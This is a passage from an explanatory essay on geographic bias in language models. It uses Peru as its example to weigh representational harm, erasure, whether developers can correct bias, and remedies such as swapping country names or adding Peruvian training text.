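"Language (Technology) is Power" recommends treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, and stating what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Its case study is about African-American English, a variety spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Some content filters rate posts in this variety as more offensive than other posts. That can make people think worse of the variety, lead websites to remove more of its speakers' posts, and force speakers to change how they write. The filters also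 continue a long history of schools, landlords and courts penalising people for speaking this way.

A similar statement for Peru might begin with Spanish children's stories that are almost never set there. The children who read them could learn that interesting things happen elsewhere, and adults abroad could learn to overlook Peru. This would harm Peruvians, including those who never use a language model, and the harm would be worse if publishers had already neglected Peru. The 2026 definition of erasure by Liu and colleagues requires researchers to state this kind of background.

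This argument is plausible for children's stories but weak for the original example. The user in Peru wants training data, which a program will process and hardly anyone will read. Invented complaints set in Miami can't lower anybody's opinion of Peru if nobody sees them. The skew in her data matters because it affects the program, so the concern is again usefulness.

Even for stories, researchers would have to show that the harm occurs. Blodgett and colleagues can draw on decades of research into how Americans treat speakers of African-American English. There is much less evidence on how Peruvians are affected when stories leave out Peru. Researchers could compare children who read different sets of stories, or ask Peruvians whether the omission bothers them, which would follow Blodgett and colleagues' advice to start from the experience of the people affected. Some omissions are obviously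 faults even without an experiment, such as a history of the Inca Empire that never mentions Peru.

### Can anyone correct the bias?

Kerche and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini compare places, think that bias is an intrinsic feature of generative AI, not an anomaly that developers can correct. They argue that surveyors, universities and publishers in Europe and North America decided for centuries which places to map and describe, and that this left gaps in the digital text language models learn from. In their view, more data or better fairness metrics would not change the social conditions that produced the gaps.

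Their experiment showed that one small model was biased in English, but it can't establish by itself that no developer could have made the model less biased. The researchers also acknowledge that forcing the model to choose a place could hide effects of anti-bias measures that ordinary users would see.

One result from Kerche and colleagues suggests that developers can change such behaviour. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, and the rate was highest for insulting questions, such as which country's people are more stupid or ugly. They suspect that training on human feedback is the reason. They could still argue that a refusal only hides an association the model has. A refusal may be enough for someone worried about insults, but it doesn't help a shopkeeper who needs a tax rate.

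Part of the dispute arises because "correct" can mean removing bias by every standard or fixing a departure from one chosen standard. No developer can remove bias by every standard at once, because the standards conflict. For example, a model can't give all countries equal shares and also give them shares in proportion to population. Danks and London accept this too, and conclude that people sometimes have to choose the least bad bias. Developers can still correct a departure from one chosen standard, as Schwöbel and colleagues did when they trained a small model until its erasure score was almost zero.

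Kerche and colleagues want companies to publish how geographically diverse their sources are, give more weight to material from local communities, and detect clichés about places. They want regulators to require separate performance figures for each region and to protect researchers who run audits. They expect these remedies to reduce harm at best and leave the causes in place. That is probably right about the causes, but fair service may not require removing them. For example, a model can give the right sales tax rate for Peru even if the web still contains far more text about the United States.

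More seriously, they warn that companies may treat a metric as a target and improve the number without changing much else. Counts of country names are especially easy to improve in this way.

### Remedies that change the count and remedies that help

Suppose a developer evens out the training text by swapping place names. A sentence like "Ana lives in Ohio and has to file her federal tax return by 15 April" becomes "Ana lives in Peru and has to file her federal tax return by 15 April." The text mentions Peru more often, but Peru has no federal tax return, so the model learns something false about the country. The swap lowers the measured favouritism but makes the model less useful to Peruvians.

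The table compares this remedy with others by their likely effects on each country's share of the model's text and on users in Peru.

| Remedy | Country shares | Usefulness in Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Swap country names in the training text | More even | Same or worse |
| Train the model to complete "I live in" in proportion to population | More even, at least for that sentence | Probably the same |
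| Give the model Peru's current tax rules when someone asks about them | Almost unchanged | Better |
| Set all the complaints in Lima at the user's request | Less even | Better |
| Add well-made Peruvian text to the training data | More Peru | Probably better |

The request to set everything in Lima is an example of what Danks and London call using one bias to compensate for another. The model favours other places over Peru, so the user or the software biases it towards Peru. Doing this for every request from a Peruvian user could cause location leakage.

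Research on gender suggests that reducing a bias inside a model can sometimes make its decisions fairer. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes a method that greatly reduced the measured gender bias of language models without making them worse at predicting text. The models' decisions in economic tasks also became fairer in many of the settings tested, but less consistently for Llama. The study did not establish that a larger reduction in bias inside the model leads to a larger improvement in its decisions.

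The analogy between gender and country is imperfect. A loan decision usually becomes fairer if the model ignores gender, so removing an association can be enough. But a Peruvian who asks about taxes needs the model to take her country into account and to know something about it. Removing associations doesn't give the model that knowledge.

A remedy for favouritism therefore has to pass two tests, one on which countries the model names and one on how well it does the work people in different countries give it. The second is harder to run because someone has to find out what that work is and collect real examples from each country. The phone company in Lima could start with a few hundred of the complaints it has received.

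Adding text from Peru has the best chance of passing both tests, because it gives the model more information about the country and makes the model more likely to name it. Kerche and colleagues suggest that companies license and digitise local archives, pay fairly for them and let communities govern their use. They add that this works only where local media exist and communities agree to let AI companies have the material.
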